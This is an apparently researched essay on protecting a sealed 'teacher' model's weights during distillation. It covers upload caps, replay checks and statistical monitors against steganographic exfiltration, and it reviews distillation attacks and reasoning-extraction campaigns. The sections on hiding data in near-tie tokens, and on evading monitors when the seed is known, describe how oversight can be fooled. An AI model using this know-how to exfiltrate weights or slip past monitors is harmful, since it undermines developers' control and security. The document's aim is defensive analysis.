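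The argument also assumes that the developer puts no serious limits on research. A company that fears a state enough to seal its best model might also restrict research, by letting agents use a weaker model and loading the teacher only for selected experiments. Thiergart and colleagues didn't plan for a seal this strict. Their main use case is a company close to automating AI research, and the enclave is supposed to protect a model that works all the time. Such a company would lose much of the model's value by restricting research, perhaps more than it gives up by not selling access.

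If the developer allows unlimited research use of the teacher, training students adds little risk, but the weights are only as safe as a busy research facility can make them. If the developer keeps the teacher in storage except for a few experiments, generating training data could account for most of the time the weights spend in memory. Even then, a developer that generated one small dataset each quarter would keep the weights in storage for more than 300 days a year.

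## Can the data leaving the enclave be limited or checked?

A developer can limit and check the outgoing data, but how well this works depends on how much the teacher produces. A text dataset of 10 billion tokens takes up 1% as much space as the teacher's weights, so it can leave over a link that is far too slow for stealing them. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens takes up ten times as much space as the weights, so any link that can carry it out in a month could carry out the weights in three days. The developer then has to rely on checking that the outgoing text is what the teacher should have written. The best published checks leave very little room for hidden data in one answer, but small amounts add up over trillions of tokens.

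### Why a slow link protects a large file

A large model's weights take up terabytes, far more than most secrets, while the text the model writes is tiny. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposes using this difference between weights and text by capping the data that can leave the building where a model runs. Attackers who controlled every computer inside could still need months or years to send the weights out. To go faster, they would have to get into the building and carry out a drive.

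A cap is also simple, since a device that only limits the speed of a cable has much less software to attack than the machines running the model. A link of 93 kilobits per second carries 1 GB a day. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave at that rate. The example teacher's weights are also 2 TB, and they would probably lose most of their value over those five and a half years.

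Greenblatt was writing about public services, where the cap has to allow for all the text customers request. He reasoned that a company whose best model writes vastly more text than it trained on would do better to spend more on training, so the number of tokens written should roughly match the number of parameters. His extreme case was a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for everyone on Earth. With very optimistic compression, the books would take up about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply rule out theft without a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee.

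A cap on outgoing data can be much tighter for a sealed teacher than for a public service. Fireworks sends its customers about 9 TB of text a day, based on the earlier estimate of 4.4 trillion generated tokens, which is more than four times the size of the example teacher. That traffic is spread over many models and machines, but a cap on it would still have to be very loose. A teacher that writes one small dataset each quarter needs to send out only 80 GB a year.

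### Limits at Anthropic and in the SL5 Standard

Anthropic has used limits of this kind since at least May 2025, when its report *Activating ASL3 protections*, published with the release of Claude Opus 4, described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. The controls rely partly on security systems that can block traffic when unusual network use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it was very difficult to steal the weights without being noticed first, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems. It gave no figures for the limits.

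The SL5 Standard calls for a harder cap. Its control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves a Weight Enclave, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The developer must also keep accounts of outgoing data, look for hidden messages and regularly test whether data can get out. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number for the cap, because they want each developer to set it according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They list the right thresholds as an open question.

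The control depends on the protected models being "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs "alternative controls", which the standard doesn't specify. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This avoids the slow link, but people then regularly carry drives out of the enclave, and drives with room for 20 TB of text could hold ten copies of the teacher.

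### Which outputs fit under a limit?

A thief could have to send much less than two terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could shrink stolen weights by 16 to 100 times, which would reduce the example teacher to between 20 and 125 GB. The table compares several outputs with the full and compressed sizes, using the bytes per token calculated earlier.

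| What leaves the enclave | Size | Multiple of the full weights | Multiple of the compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for 10 million answers | 10 MB | 0.000005 | under 0.001 |
| Text of 10 billion tokens | 20 GB | 0.01 | 0.16–1 |
| Scores for 30 billion student-written tokens | 60 GB | 0.03 | 0.5–3 |
| Text of 70 billion tokens | 140 GB | 0.07 | 1.1–7 |
| The trained student | 200 GB | 0.1 | 1.6–10 |
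| 12 random draws for each of 10 billion tokens | 360 GB | 0.18 | 3–18 |
| Top 256 probabilities for 10 billion tokens | 10 TB | 5 | 80–500 |
| Text of 10 trillion tokens | 20 TB | 10 | 160–1,000 |
| Top 256 probabilities for 10 trillion tokens | 10 PB | 5,000 | 80,000–500,000 |

The standard's assumption clearly holds for grades. It also holds for post-training text if the thief has to send the full weights, but by a much smaller margin if the thief can compress them. It fails by a wide margin for bulk text. Format matters as well as token count, since a list of 256 probabilities per token makes even the small dataset five times larger than the teacher.

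Suppose the developer sets the cap so that each dataset takes 30 days to leave. The 20 GB of text then needs a link of about 62 kilobits per second. A thief who took over the whole link would need 3,000 days to extract the full weights and 30 to 190 days to extract the compressed ones. The 20 TB of text needs a link 1,000 times faster, which could carry the full weights in three days and the compressed ones in 45 minutes to five hours.

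These are worst cases, because a thief who used the whole link would leave no room for the dataset, and staff would notice when it didn't arrive. On the slower link, a thief who took only 1% of the traffic would need at least 3,000 days, even with the strongest compression. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks and give staff time to step in, and thefts so slow that the model is out of date by the time they finish. A developer with a small dataset can probably make theft very slow, but if the dataset is 10 trillion tokens of text, a theft could finish before anyone starts an investigation.

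Unlike the operator of a public service, the developer of a sealed teacher knows in advance how many bytes each job will produce. It can therefore cap the total data sent as well as the speed, and unplug the link when the job is done.

### Making the outputs smaller

Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs inside the enclave so that less has to leave. The developer can strip the model's reasoning, combine results, or send only a high-level plan for a weaker model to carry out. In the earlier example, where the teacher wrote three tokens of reasoning for each token kept, stripping the reasoning cuts the outgoing text by three quarters. It also removes material that a student could have learned from.

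Lossless compression shrinks text without discarding any of it. A small language model can do this by predicting each next token, since a well-predicted token takes very few bits to record. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about work by Rinberg, Carrell and others, reports that an open 7-billion-parameter model reduced chatbot answers to 18% of their original size. Versions of the model tuned to particular subjects reduced them to 9%. The common program gzip reduces ordinary text to about 33%.

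If plain text takes about 4.5 bytes per token, compressing it to 9% leaves 0.4 bytes, a fifth of the figure used in the table. The small dataset would shrink to 4 GB, and the developer could make the link five times slower. This would tighten a limit that already works for the small dataset, but the limit still wouldn't work for the largest job, because ten trillion tokens would come to 4 TB, twice the size of the full weights. A small experiment in Greenblatt's post got below 1 bit per token, but only for text in which the stronger model always chose its most likely token, which is unusual for training data.

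The same researchers tested a more radical method in which a small model attempts a problem, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises its answer. Only ten bits per problem have to leave the stronger model. When Anthropic's small model Haiku questioned the larger Opus, it corrected 23% to 72% of its wrong answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. A student could train on the corrected answers, and the teacher's replies for 10 million problems would fit in 12.5 MB. But on several of the easier tests Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the teacher may add little there. The method also can't supply a fact that the small model's questions don't cover.

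### The student as an outgoing file

If the student trains inside the enclave, the developer doesn't have to send out text or probabilities. Only the finished student leaves, and it is 200 GB whether it learned from 10 billion tokens or from petabytes of probabilities. Thiergart and colleagues recommend moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, though training there has drawbacks.

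The file is small enough to meet the standard's assumption but very hard to inspect. The student's weights are 200 billion numbers with no obvious meaning, so a person can't check them by reading a sample, as they could with text. Slight changes to many of the numbers would barely affect how the student behaves, so the file could carry other data without failing any test of the student's abilities. If a tenth of the file were hidden data, that would be 20 GB, the size of the whole teacher at the strongest compression. The file will leave the secure network because the student is a public product.

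Trusted machines could check the student's weights by repeating the training and comparing the two files. This would take a lot of computing, and it might not work because small numerical differences accumulate during training. A trusted machine could instead round the weights more coarsely before release, which should destroy data hidden in their fine detail. The published replay checks cover only text, so they can't check the weights file.

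Training the student outside the enclave, on the wider SL5 Network, avoids much of the problem. The training machines there never hold the teacher's weights, so the only teacher weights that could end up in the student's file are any that someone had already smuggled out with the training data. The developer then has to check text at the enclave boundary, which is much easier than checking weights.

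### How a replay check works

An attacker who controls the machines running the teacher can hide the weights in ordinary-looking text. Language usually offers several acceptable next words, and the choice between them can carry a secret message to someone who knows the code. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. Karvonen proposed using a second language model to flag outgoing text that looked improbable, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a capable attacker can hide data in text that still looks natural.

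A replay check is possible because a starting number, the seed, determines all of a model's pseudo-random choices. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can work out which token the software should have picked at every position.

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.60 for "tea", 0.39 for "coffee" and 0.01 for "gravel". One common method gives each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, so "tea" gets 0 to 0.60 and "coffee" gets 0.60 to 0.99. If the seed produces 0.45, the software must pick "tea". If an attacker sends "coffee" instead to encode part of a secret message, a trusted machine can detect the mismatch.

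The trusted machine can check an answer without writing it again. It scores the prompt and the finished answer, and at every position compares the token the seed would produce with the one in the text. At the speeds assumed earlier, checking every token this way would require 10% to 33% more chips than writing the answers alone.

Uncompromised machines also produce some mismatches. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order a chip uses varies with its load. If the seed produces 0.5999, a tiny error in the probability of "tea" can change the choice to "coffee". When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5% of positions led to more than one next token. On their own machine, running a small open model, only 0.2% did. An attacker can hide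 data among these near-ties, so it matters how much data they can hold.

### How much data can still get through?

Rinberg and colleagues answered it with a worst-case calculation. If the check would accept any token in a set $A_t$ at position $t$, an attacker can use the choice to send at most $\log_2|A_t|$ bits there. Over a whole answer,

$$\text{hidden bits} \le \sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position can carry information only if more than one token is acceptable there, and two acceptable tokens allow one bit. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were near-ties. If each near-tie has two acceptable tokens, an answer can carry about 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 for an unchecked answer.

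In practice, the checking software needs a threshold for how unlikely a token must be before it is flagged. One test used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens from four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left under 0.5% of the original capacity for smuggling data out, and wrongly flagged under 1% of legitimate tokens. A theft that would take one day without the check would take more than 200 days with it. The check was slightly weaker with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

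In the running example, 0.5% of the small dataset is 100 MB, far less than even the most compressed version of the teacher. For 10 trillion tokens it is 100 GB, which is 5% of the full weights but possibly all of the compressed weights. The true leak should be smaller, since the calculation assumes the attacker encodes the hidden message as efficiently as possible. However, the researchers did not determine whether an attacker could find prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversations do.

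The guarantee also depends on the assumptions that the trusted machine runs its code as written and that the logs contain every prompt, answer and seed exactly as sent. The attacker must be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the developer will check. No data may leave by another route, such as the timing of the answers, and the trusted machine must not leak anything itself.

The trusted machine only has to report whether an answer passed, so the developer can restrict its output very tightly. It doesn't need to be fast, so it can run simple code, or an old version from before a suspected break-in. But it needs the teacher's weights, so it has to be inside the enclave, where it adds another readable copy of them. An attacker who got into the inference machines through a flaw in the chips could use the same flaw to get into the trusted machine.

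### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can hide so little in each answer that no single token looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combined evidence across answers. Their monitor looks for mismatches that rounding errors are unlikely to explain, because the seed's choice was well ahead of the alternatives. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

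$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 2. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest teacher the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the score doesn't grow on average. If an attacker raises the share of answers with a mismatch to half, the score typically passes the alarm level of 200 after about 13 answers. The monitor runs seven versions of this test, from small leads to large ones, and averages their scores.

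The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs. By contrast, a test that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would raise thousands of false alarms over a dataset of millions of answers. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as when the developer measured $q$.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open models. For each setting, they used 1,000 sequences of 250 answers, drawn repeatedly from the same 250 test prompts. They compared attackers who didn't know the seed with attackers who did and could therefore limit their changes to near-ties.

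| Model | Does the attacker know the seed? | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | No | 0.10–0.18 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Yes | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught attackers without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm on honest answers. Knowing the seed helped attackers a great deal on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixtures of experts. These produced three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the other two models, which made tampering harder to distinguish from honest errors. The researchers suggest this may be because a small rounding error can send a token to a different expert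 and change the result more than usual, but four models are too few to confirm it. The example teacher is also a mixture of experts, so it may have the same weakness.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier detector, using its recommended settings and raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every attack by someone without the seed and raised false alarms in nearly every honest sequence. The attackers had chosen likely tokens, which the detector classed as only suspicious, while honest rounding errors sometimes produced unlikely tokens, which it classed as dangerous. This is strong evidence against using that detector as a simple alarm, but it doesn't overturn the limit on hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for single tokens. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers, so they are not rival projects.

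### Small leaks over trillions of tokens

The highest rate that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 0.03 bits per token. Over the largest job, this would carry

$$\frac{0.03 \times 10^{13}}{8} \approx 37 \text{ GB}$$

or about 2% of the full weights. A thief who could compress the teacher to 20 GB would have room for all of it. The small dataset would carry only 37 MB, so even a thief with the strongest compression would need more than 500 such datasets.

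An attacker who goes unnoticed for 250 answers may still be caught over a longer run. Suppose 75% of honest answers contain some kind of mismatch and the attacker raises this to 76%. The difference would be undetectable in 250 answers, because chance alone moves the share by a few percentage points. If the monitor had an accurate figure for the honest rate, it would reach its alarm level after about 20,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 0.2% of the small dataset and a far smaller share of the largest job, which contains 10 billion answers. At 0.03 bits per token, the attacker would have received 75 kilobytes by then.

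The monitor would need much better calibration to do this. In the experiments, the researchers estimated the honest rates from only 125 answers per model. Even if none of the 125 contained a certain kind of mismatch, they had to allow for it appearing in up to 5.6% of honest answers. With 100,000 trusted answers and no such mismatch, that figure would fall to about 0.007%. A developer building a dataset of 10 million answers could easily produce that many trusted ones, provided it was sure that nobody had tampered with the machines beforehand.

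More data doesn't help detect an attacker who matches the honest pattern exactly, because there is no excess to find. It is unknown whether anyone could do this for months on a model of the teacher's size.

Neither limits nor replay checks can stop the theft of a very small secret. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about nine answers at 0.03 bits per token. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the teacher could then use the key to decrypt the weights, so the keys to stored copies must never be on the machines that run the model.

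### Why teacher inference suits replay checks

Requests to a public model service are hard to replay because customers choose the prompts and settings and may object to logging. The developer of a sealed teacher already controls the inputs and the software, so it only has to fix the seeds in advance and calibrate the monitor on a random sample of the job's prompts.

The developer can also hold the whole dataset inside the enclave until the check is finished. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking answers that fail and generating them again, and the delay matters little when producing a dataset. The developer could check every answer in a small job and a random sample in a large one. If 1% of the answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The check has to happen before the developer removes the teacher's reasoning, because the trusted machine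 needs the full text to calculate the probabilities.

Keeping the seed off the machines that run the teacher would help even more, because the monitor quickly caught attackers who didn't know the seed. A small separate system could supply the randomness one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues expect this to add little overhead compared with running the model, although it takes careful engineering.

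Lists of probabilities are much harder to check. Rounding errors change the last digits of almost every number, so those digits could carry hidden data without looking wrong. If just one bit in each of 256 probabilities is free to vary, each token position can hold 32 bytes of hidden data, or 320 GB over 10 billion tokens. The developer could round the numbers more coarsely, or have the trusted machine compute the final list, but the second option would mean doing the whole scoring job twice.

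Even a successful attack on the enclave gets the hidden data only as far as the training machines on the air-gapped SL5 Network. The thief also needs a person or compromised machine on the receiving side to copy the dataset out of a second secure area. The public receives only the student, which doesn't keep most of its training text word for word.

In the experiments of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the receiver also needed the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens to decode the message. Top-256 lists contain these probabilities, so a developer can withhold them by sending out only plain text. This doesn't close the channel completely, because an attacker could use a slower code that works from the text alone. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a smaller model distilled from the protected one could supply close estimates of its probabilities, and the public student is such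 a model.

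## What could a thief do with the outputs or the students alone?

A thief who stole the dataset could train a model with some of the teacher's skills, and a thief who stole a student could run it without the developer's safeguards. Neither would have the teacher itself, so sealing it protects only the abilities that the dataset and the students don't pass on. Sealing therefore matters more the further the students fall short of the teacher.

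### Three possible losses

| Stolen item | Size in the example | What the thief can do | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's weights | 2 TB | Put any task to it, retrain it, and have it write unlimited training data | The developer's later improvements |
| Post-training dataset of 10 billion tokens | 20 GB as text | Train other models on it | Answers to any question the developer didn't ask |
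| Student's weights | 200 GB | Run and retrain the student without restrictions or monitoring | Whatever the student failed to learn |

The SL5 project's *Threat Model* counts a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend, because an attacker could use them to distill or reverse-engineer the model. The dataset is also easier to reach than the teacher. If the student trains outside the enclave, its training data sits on the wider SL5 Network, where the rules are looser, and at 20 GB the dataset fits on a memory stick.

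### Can outsiders learn from a model's outputs?

The best evidence about outsiders comes from adversarial distillation, which means training a model on another developer's outputs without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary requests. They mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria and spell out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

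Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of written answers that, by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used to train R1. It says even a third of Lambert's total would be orders of magnitude larger. A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, but the three campaigns differed greatly in size. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 to 85 billion, and DeepSeek only 1.5 to 4 billion, which is less than R1's dataset.

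These volumes show that the companies wanted Claude's outputs, but not how much their models learned from them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a statement from November 2026, describes a more direct test. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trained two copies of one model on programming and defensive security work done by a model of its Astra class. One copy learned from the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that users can see, and the other from the full reasoning. Both then had a little reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

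| Student trained on | ExploitBench, before and after reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 13.9% → 26.2% | 1.5% → 30.6% |
| Full reasoning | 20.3% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens. But with about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, with 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full reasoning. Full reasoning may teach a student to work at length, which helps only if the budget allows it. The experiment compares two kinds of teacher text, so it doesn't measure what either student gained over a model with no teacher. OpenAI plans to repeat it with other students and training methods.

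### How much did the campaigns help rivals?

American security agencies and several AI researchers disagree sharply about how much distillation helps. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says it greatly shortened their development times. The agencies infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that competitive companies wouldn't pay for this data if it didn't help them. The scale of the campaigns and the spending on data are good evidence that the companies expected a benefit, but weak evidence of how large it was.

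Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He thinks the other two campaigns were large enough to improve a model noticeably, but doubts that they were crucial, mainly because the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that distillation mostly gives a model its first examples of a skill, before a long process of further training. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

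*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same case and cites an experiment in DeepSeek's original R1 report. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the strongest American models would be a temporary setback, mainly for China's smaller independent developers.

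The two sides disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, but Lambert thought the two models were released too close together for Fable 5 to have had any effect. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the accused companies have.

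The sceptics' argument also implies that a stolen dataset would help most with problems the thief's model never solves, because reinforcement learning makes little progress without a few successes to reward. Lambert's example of useful distillation is a physics benchmark on which American models were far ahead, where a first set of worked solutions could get a weaker model started. A sealed teacher would presumably be furthest ahead on problems like these. A state-backed laboratory with good training systems could use the dataset to get past the difficult first step, but it would still have most of the work to do.

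### Why the internal dataset is worth more than public answers

MiniMax probably collected at least 13 times as many tokens from Claude as the 10 billion in the example dataset. But the internal dataset should be worth far more per token to a thief, because the developer has already done much of the work of turning answers into training material.

Much of that work is choosing the prompts. Lambert finds that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset, which typically has about a million of them. A thief gets the developer's prompts along with the answers, and can see from them which skills the developer thought worth teaching. The thief also gets answers with the failures already removed, without having to run the teacher, which under the earlier assumptions writes 16 tokens for every token in the final dataset.

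Internal data may also include reasoning that public services hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign in the summer of 2026 to extract such reasoning. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out in plain text. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but published no evidence. Even if every prompt had succeeded, the attackers would have had reasoning for less than 2% as many problems as a million-prompt dataset contains.

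The public route has since become much harder. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers tried to extract reasoning from earlier prompts in a conversation. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 日本時事新聞 reported. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. A sealed teacher has no public route, so anyone who wants its outputs has to break in or bribe someone, or else settle for the student's outputs.

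A stolen dataset is also more reliable than answers collected through a public service. The three agencies advise American developers who suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly so that they are less useful for training, and a developer wouldn't do this to its own training data.

Finally, the dataset may contain the teacher's probabilities. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, explains that a company distilling its own model can use the model's probabilities or hidden states, while outsiders often have only its answers. A thief who stole both the student and the dataset could continue the student's training on the original data, because the student already has the vocabulary needed to use the stored probabilities.

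Some outputs are much less useful to steal. Grades are of little use without the answers they refer to, and on-policy scores apply only to text that one student wrote at one point in its training. Even good answers don't suit every model. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen data from a particular teacher make a student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model than expected.

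### What probabilities reveal about the teacher

Detailed probabilities can also expose part of the teacher's design. The logits $z$ are the teacher's hidden state $h$ multiplied by its output matrix $W$:

$$z = Wh$$

In the running example, $h$ has 10,000 numbers and $z$ has 200,000, so the logits can't vary freely. In a model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each set of three logits is a point in space, but all the points lie on one plane. Someone who plotted enough points would see that the hidden state has two numbers and learn something about $W$ from the plane's tilt.

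The same method works in more dimensions. Taking the logarithm of the probabilities gives the logits, apart from a constant at each position. With full probabilities from a little over 10,000 positions, a thief could count the independent directions in which the logits vary and so find the size of the hidden state. The thief could also recover the output matrix, but only up to an unknown transformation, because for any invertible matrix $A$

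$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah)$$

and the logits are the same either way.

Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they extracted the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its full output matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's service returned only a few top probabilities, but customers could raise the logit of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore work out the missing logits by repeating a prompt with different tokens raised. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to make the attack harder.

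A thief with a stolen file can't repeat prompts in this way, so what they can learn depends heavily on the file's format. A top-256 list gives 256 numbers per position, but the hidden state behind it has 10,000 unknowns. Each new position adds far more unknowns than equations, so even 10 billion positions wouldn't reveal the output matrix by this method. Full probabilities would reveal it, but a developer is unlikely to store them. Stored hidden states reveal their size immediately, and if the output matrix leaves the enclave with them, the thief doesn't need to calculate it.

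Even a complete output matrix would be only 0.1% of the example teacher's weights, and it is the easiest part to recover because it is a single multiplication at the end. The earlier layers combine many steps that are not simple multiplications, including attention and the choice of experts. The logits contain only the combined result, and the 2024 method can't separate the steps. Probabilities stolen from a sealed teacher are therefore valuable mainly as good training material.

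### What stealing the student adds

Outsiders can already use the public student, and can try to distill it through its API. Their own model would gain some of the teacher's skills without their stealing anything. CNAS warns that once one developer has distilled a stronger model's abilities into its own model and released it, others can freely distill the released model. Sealing the teacher doesn't end adversarial distillation, but limits it to what the student can do.

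A thief who steals the student's weights no longer has to deal with account bans, usage limits or software that screens requests, and can train the student to stop refusing dangerous requests. The thief can also read all the student's output probabilities and use the student as a teacher.

Retraining is probably the most serious of these. In OpenAI's experiment, the student that had learned from summaries scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro, and a little reinforcement learning raised this to 30.6%. The student that had learned from full reasoning started at 13.3% but finished only 8 points ahead. Anyone who has a released model's weights may therefore need only a little training to give it a skill it seems almost to lack. A customer who can only send requests can't train the model this way.

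### How large is the gap between student and teacher?

Sealing the teacher protects little if a thief can steal a student that is nearly as good, but a much worse student gives customers a much weaker product. Figures that DeepSeek and Meta published in early 2025 show how widely the gap between student and teacher can vary. DeepSeek trained its students on R1's written answers, and Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's probabilities.

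| Teacher and student | Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and a 7-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 55.5% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth and Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 73.7% | 69.8% |
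| | LiveCodeBench, programming | 49.4% | 43.4% |

R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, so its 32-billion-parameter student takes nearly as much computing per token. The smaller student takes about a fifth as much as R1, which is closer to the running example, but it trails R1 by more than 20 points. Maverick has a seventeenth of Behemoth's active parameters but trailed it by just 4 to 6 points. Maverick's gap was probably smaller largely because it learned from its teacher during pretraining and had 400 billion total parameters. Behemoth was also still in training, so its final lead might have been larger. These tests are now largely too easy for newer models, and a small gap on an easy test can hide a large one on harder work.

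The gap can close completely for a narrow skill. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) reported in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that their 120-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on a test of financial reasoning, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 81.9%. They also found that a model trained on its own outputs did as well as one taught by a more advanced model. A student can also overtake its teacher in general use. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

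Customers and thieves compare the student with different things, which makes the dilemma less severe. Customers compare it with rival products, so it can sell well even if it is far behind a teacher that nobody else can use. A thief's gain from stealing the teacher depends on how much better it is than the best model they could get otherwise, including the stolen student. If rivals soon sell a model as good as the teacher, the seal will have protected very little, however far behind it the student was.

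### Can a developer leave out the dangerous skills?

Even a modest gap between teacher and student can matter a great deal in a long task. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, and one failure ends it. A teacher that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the attack 36% of the time, while a student that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes it 12% of the time. A short-lived gap can be useful too. If the teacher is six months ahead at finding software flaws, its developer has six months to help others fix those flaws before an attacker has a model that can find them.

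The developer can also try to widen the gap between student and teacher in the skills that a state would most want to steal. It chooses every prompt, so it could have the teacher write about law, accounting and ordinary programming, but not about pathogens or breaking into computers. The student could then be close to its teacher on most of what customers pay for, and far behind on those skills.

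Some evidence suggests that a student doesn't pick up everything from its teacher. Yu and colleagues used a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as a teacher. Its answers showed 45 points more censorship on China-sensitive questions than on similar control questions. Students trained on its outputs got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from. However, censorship is a habit, and a habit may be much easier to avoid passing on than an ability that overlaps with useful abilities.

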